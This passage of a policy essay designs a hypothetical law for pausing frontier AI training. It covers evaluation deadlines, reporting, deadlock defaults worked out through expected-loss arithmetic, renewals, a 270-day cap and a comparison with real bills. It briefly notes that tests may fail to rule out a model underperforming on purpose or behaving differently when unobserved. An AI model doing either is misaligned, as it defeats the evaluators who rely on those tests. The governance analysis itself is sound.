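Ninety days should be enough for a narrow question such as the one about networks, provided the evaluators have full access from the first week. It would probably not be enough to learn how a model behaves unobserved, or to rule out that it performed below its real ability in the tests. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, go further and argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what dangers a model might pose later. They fear that companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

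This is a serious objection to any regulator that certifies models as safe. It applies less to a measurable threshold, but a regulator that ends a pause should say that it has ruled out only one danger.

The evidence is due on day 60 rather than day 89 to leave time for the developer to reply and the committee to ask for more. The Zika research showed that 60 days can be long enough to answer a narrow scientific question.

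### Reporting during the pause

Since the developer holds nearly all the evidence, the law has to specify what the developer must hand over. Within 48 hours of the order, the developer must state publicly that it has stopped the run and give the evaluators its records of chip use. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes the question of what regulators should do when routine monitoring raises an alarm, with sending in inspectors and reviewing logs as examples of more reliable checks. A regulator could use both fairly easily here because it already knows which computers to look at.

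The exemption for safety work is the most likely loophole. Anthropic has a similar exemption in its 14-day rule, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work and what as capabilities work. In the hypothetical case, an evaluator has to approve each exempt job before it starts, which will slow some useful research.

A developer that delivers its evidence late shouldn't benefit from the delay, so each day it is late postpones the day-90 decision by a day. Fines are less certain to work. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Ninety days of defiance would cost at most $1.8 billion, less than 0.2 percent of the value of a trillion-dollar company.

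### Day 90: if nobody decides

The committee may fail to decide on day 90. One member might be ill and the others split seven to seven, or a court might stop the meeting. The law has to specify whether the pause then lapses or continues.

Let *p* be the chance that the finding is right, *H* the loss from wrongly resuming, and *C* the loss from ninety more days of needless halt. If the pause lapses, the expected loss is *pH*. If it continues, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. Letting it lapse is therefore better only when

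*pH* < (1 − *p*)*C*,

or, put another way, when *p* is below *C*/(*H* + *C*). Suppose *H* is ten times *C*. The break-even point is then one in eleven, or about 9 percent, which is why the law's standard of one in ten is reasonable.

| Chance that the finding is right | Expected loss if the pause lapses | Expected loss if it continues | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5*C* | 0.95*C* | Lapse |
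| 20% | 2.0*C* | 0.8*C* | Continue |
| 66% (the invented case) | 6.6*C* | 0.34*C* | Continue |

The answer depends heavily on how bad the harm would be. If *H* were equal to *C*, lapsing would be the better default if the chance were below 50 percent, but if *H* were a hundred times *C*, the chance would have to be below 1 percent.

The calculation also rests on three assumptions:

- If the finding is right, the extra ninety days prevent the whole loss.
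- A halt that turns out to be justified costs nothing worth counting.
- Deadlock is equally likely whether the finding is right or wrong.

The first assumption is optimistic. If the extra time removed only a tenth of the risk, the benefit of continuing at *p* = 20 percent would fall from 2.0*C* to 0.2*C*, and letting the pause lapse would be better. The second assumption also favours a longer pause, because even a justified halt delays useful work.

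The third assumption can change the answer in either direction. Suppose *p* is 20 percent, and the committee deadlocks in 60 percent of cases where the finding is wrong but only 20 percent of cases where it is right, because real danger tends to convince people. A deadlock is then a sign that the finding is wrong and lowers *p* to about 8 percent, which makes lapsing slightly better. But suppose developers obstruct the committee mainly when they have something to hide, so the two rates are reversed. A deadlock then raises *p* to 43 percent, and lapsing would be a bad mistake.

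Either default also gives somebody a reason to prevent a decision. If the pause lapses unless the committee votes to extend it, the developer gains from a deadlock. It could send the committee more documents than it can read on day 59, challenge a member's impartiality, or persuade a sympathetic member not to attend. If the pause continues unless the committee votes to end it, its supporters gain from preventing that vote. A member who wants AI development to stop altogether, or who has ties to a competitor, could keep asking for one more test.

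The law can make blocking less rewarding. In the invented case, a missed decision extends the pause once, by thirty days. If the committee still can't decide, the regulator's head must decide and publish the reasons. Tedros had a similar role over mpox in 2022. If the regulator's head also does nothing, the pause lapses. That is the wrong default at 66 percent, but one named official would be responsible for the lapse and would find it hard to explain.

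### The two renewals

On day 90, the invented committee votes nine to six to renew the pause. The first ninety days gave evaluators time to find out whether the model was dangerous, and they found that it probably is. A longer pause now helps only if the developer uses the time to make the model less dangerous or harder to steal. The renewal should therefore come with a list of repairs, such as moving the model's weights to more secure computers or adding outside monitors. The developer can ask for an early end to the pause when it has made them.

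A rule against renewing the pause without new evidence wouldn't stop routine renewals. The polio committee has had plenty of new information and has still kept renewing. The rule would also reward a developer for making new evidence hard to get. It would be better to require new tests for renewal, whatever they show.

Another option is to require a two-thirds majority, which is ten votes on a committee of fifteen. The nine-to-six vote to renew on day 90 would then have failed. A two-thirds rule is another way of choosing the default, and the calculation above suggests that it would be a mistake for the first renewal, when the danger is serious and the developer has had no time to make repairs.

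It is easier to defend for the second renewal, on day 180. By then the developer should have done most of the work, so *H* should be smaller, while the downside of waiting has probably grown. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that the United States and China both observe. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time a country would need to catch up with the frozen frontier by cheating falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. On average, each ninety-day term shortens the leader's safety margin by a little over three weeks.

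A pause in only one country would cost its developers more than that. If *C* doubled by day 180 and *H* stayed the same, the break-even chance would rise from 9 to 17 percent.

### Day 270: a limit that a new finding can't reset

WHO's limit on renewals failed for polio and COVID-19, possibly because each new determination of an emergency could count as a fresh start. The hypothetical law is meant to prevent this by attaching the limit to the model. The regulator can pause a model's training for 270 days in total, or 300 if the committee once fails to decide on time. A later finding does not restart the count, even if it concerns a different danger. The limit also covers any model the developer builds from the same weights, so that the regulator cannot restart the count when the developer renames the model.

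This is strict, and it could go wrong. An evaluator might discover on day 250 that the model can also help someone make a biological weapon, leaving the regulator only 20 days to respond. The same problem arises if the original danger remains. At a 66 percent chance, letting training resume on day 270 has an expected loss of 6.6*C*, unless the repairs have reduced it.

A court could handle these cases. Anthropic's draft would bring in a judge at the start, when the evidence is weakest. A judge would be more useful at the end, with nine months of test results to examine and no reason to defend the earlier renewals. The regulator could ask the judge for a longer halt but couldn't grant one.

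The better outcome is a permanent rule that makes a longer halt unnecessary. It might let developers train models above the threshold only on secured computers with outside monitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a similar principle for legislation. As Parekh (2026) describes it in the newsletter *AI*, capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match their capabilities.

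Officials should start drafting the permanent rule on day 90, when it first becomes likely that they will need it, and publish it by day 180. WHO issued its standing recommendations a few days late and this did little harm, but under this law a gap that long would be enough time to resume training. The rule also needs funding. An AI rule that called for outside monitors would achieve little if nobody had trained or paid any, just as WHO's mpox advice could achieve little without a vaccine supply.

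### How real proposals compare

Amodei's waiting period is the real proposal most like the invented law, though it would restrict how developers use a finished model rather than pause training. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the waiting period is too short and says the industry could still get "dangerously close to the line".

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes a pause that would last until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Their summary gives no date for this, so if Congress were slow to fund the agency, the pause could last for years without anyone deciding that it should. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

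Two international proposals also depend more on conditions than on dates. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Governments would raise the cap once a stated condition was met. Progress would continue under the cap because developers would still find better training data and algorithms.

A group of more than two dozen researchers has proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips that can only run existing ones. Members of the group write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that the pause's length would depend partly on how quickly training became more efficient. Such a pause couldn't lapse over a weekend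 by mistake, but it would also be very hard to undo if the danger proved smaller than feared, because factories would have to switch back.

| Proposal | What starts the halt | Length | What ends or extends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented law | A test result near a danger threshold | 90 days | Two renewals, then a court or a permanent rule |
| Amodei's waiting period | Every new frontier model | 60 to 90 days | An agency can extend it |
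| Sanders and Casar | The bill becoming law | No fixed term | The new agency's rules and reviews |
| Finke | An international agreement | No fixed term | A stated condition |
| Hardwired pause | Controls on chip production | About ten years | Partly, gains in training efficiency |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A judge's order | None reported | None reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An order after an incident | None reported | None reported |

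The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to the invented law in who decides. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown by itself, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. But the bill wouldn't apply in the invented case. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, and that it doesn't count incidents during structured testing. The model in the invented case is still in training, so it has no customers, and the evidence against it came from a test.
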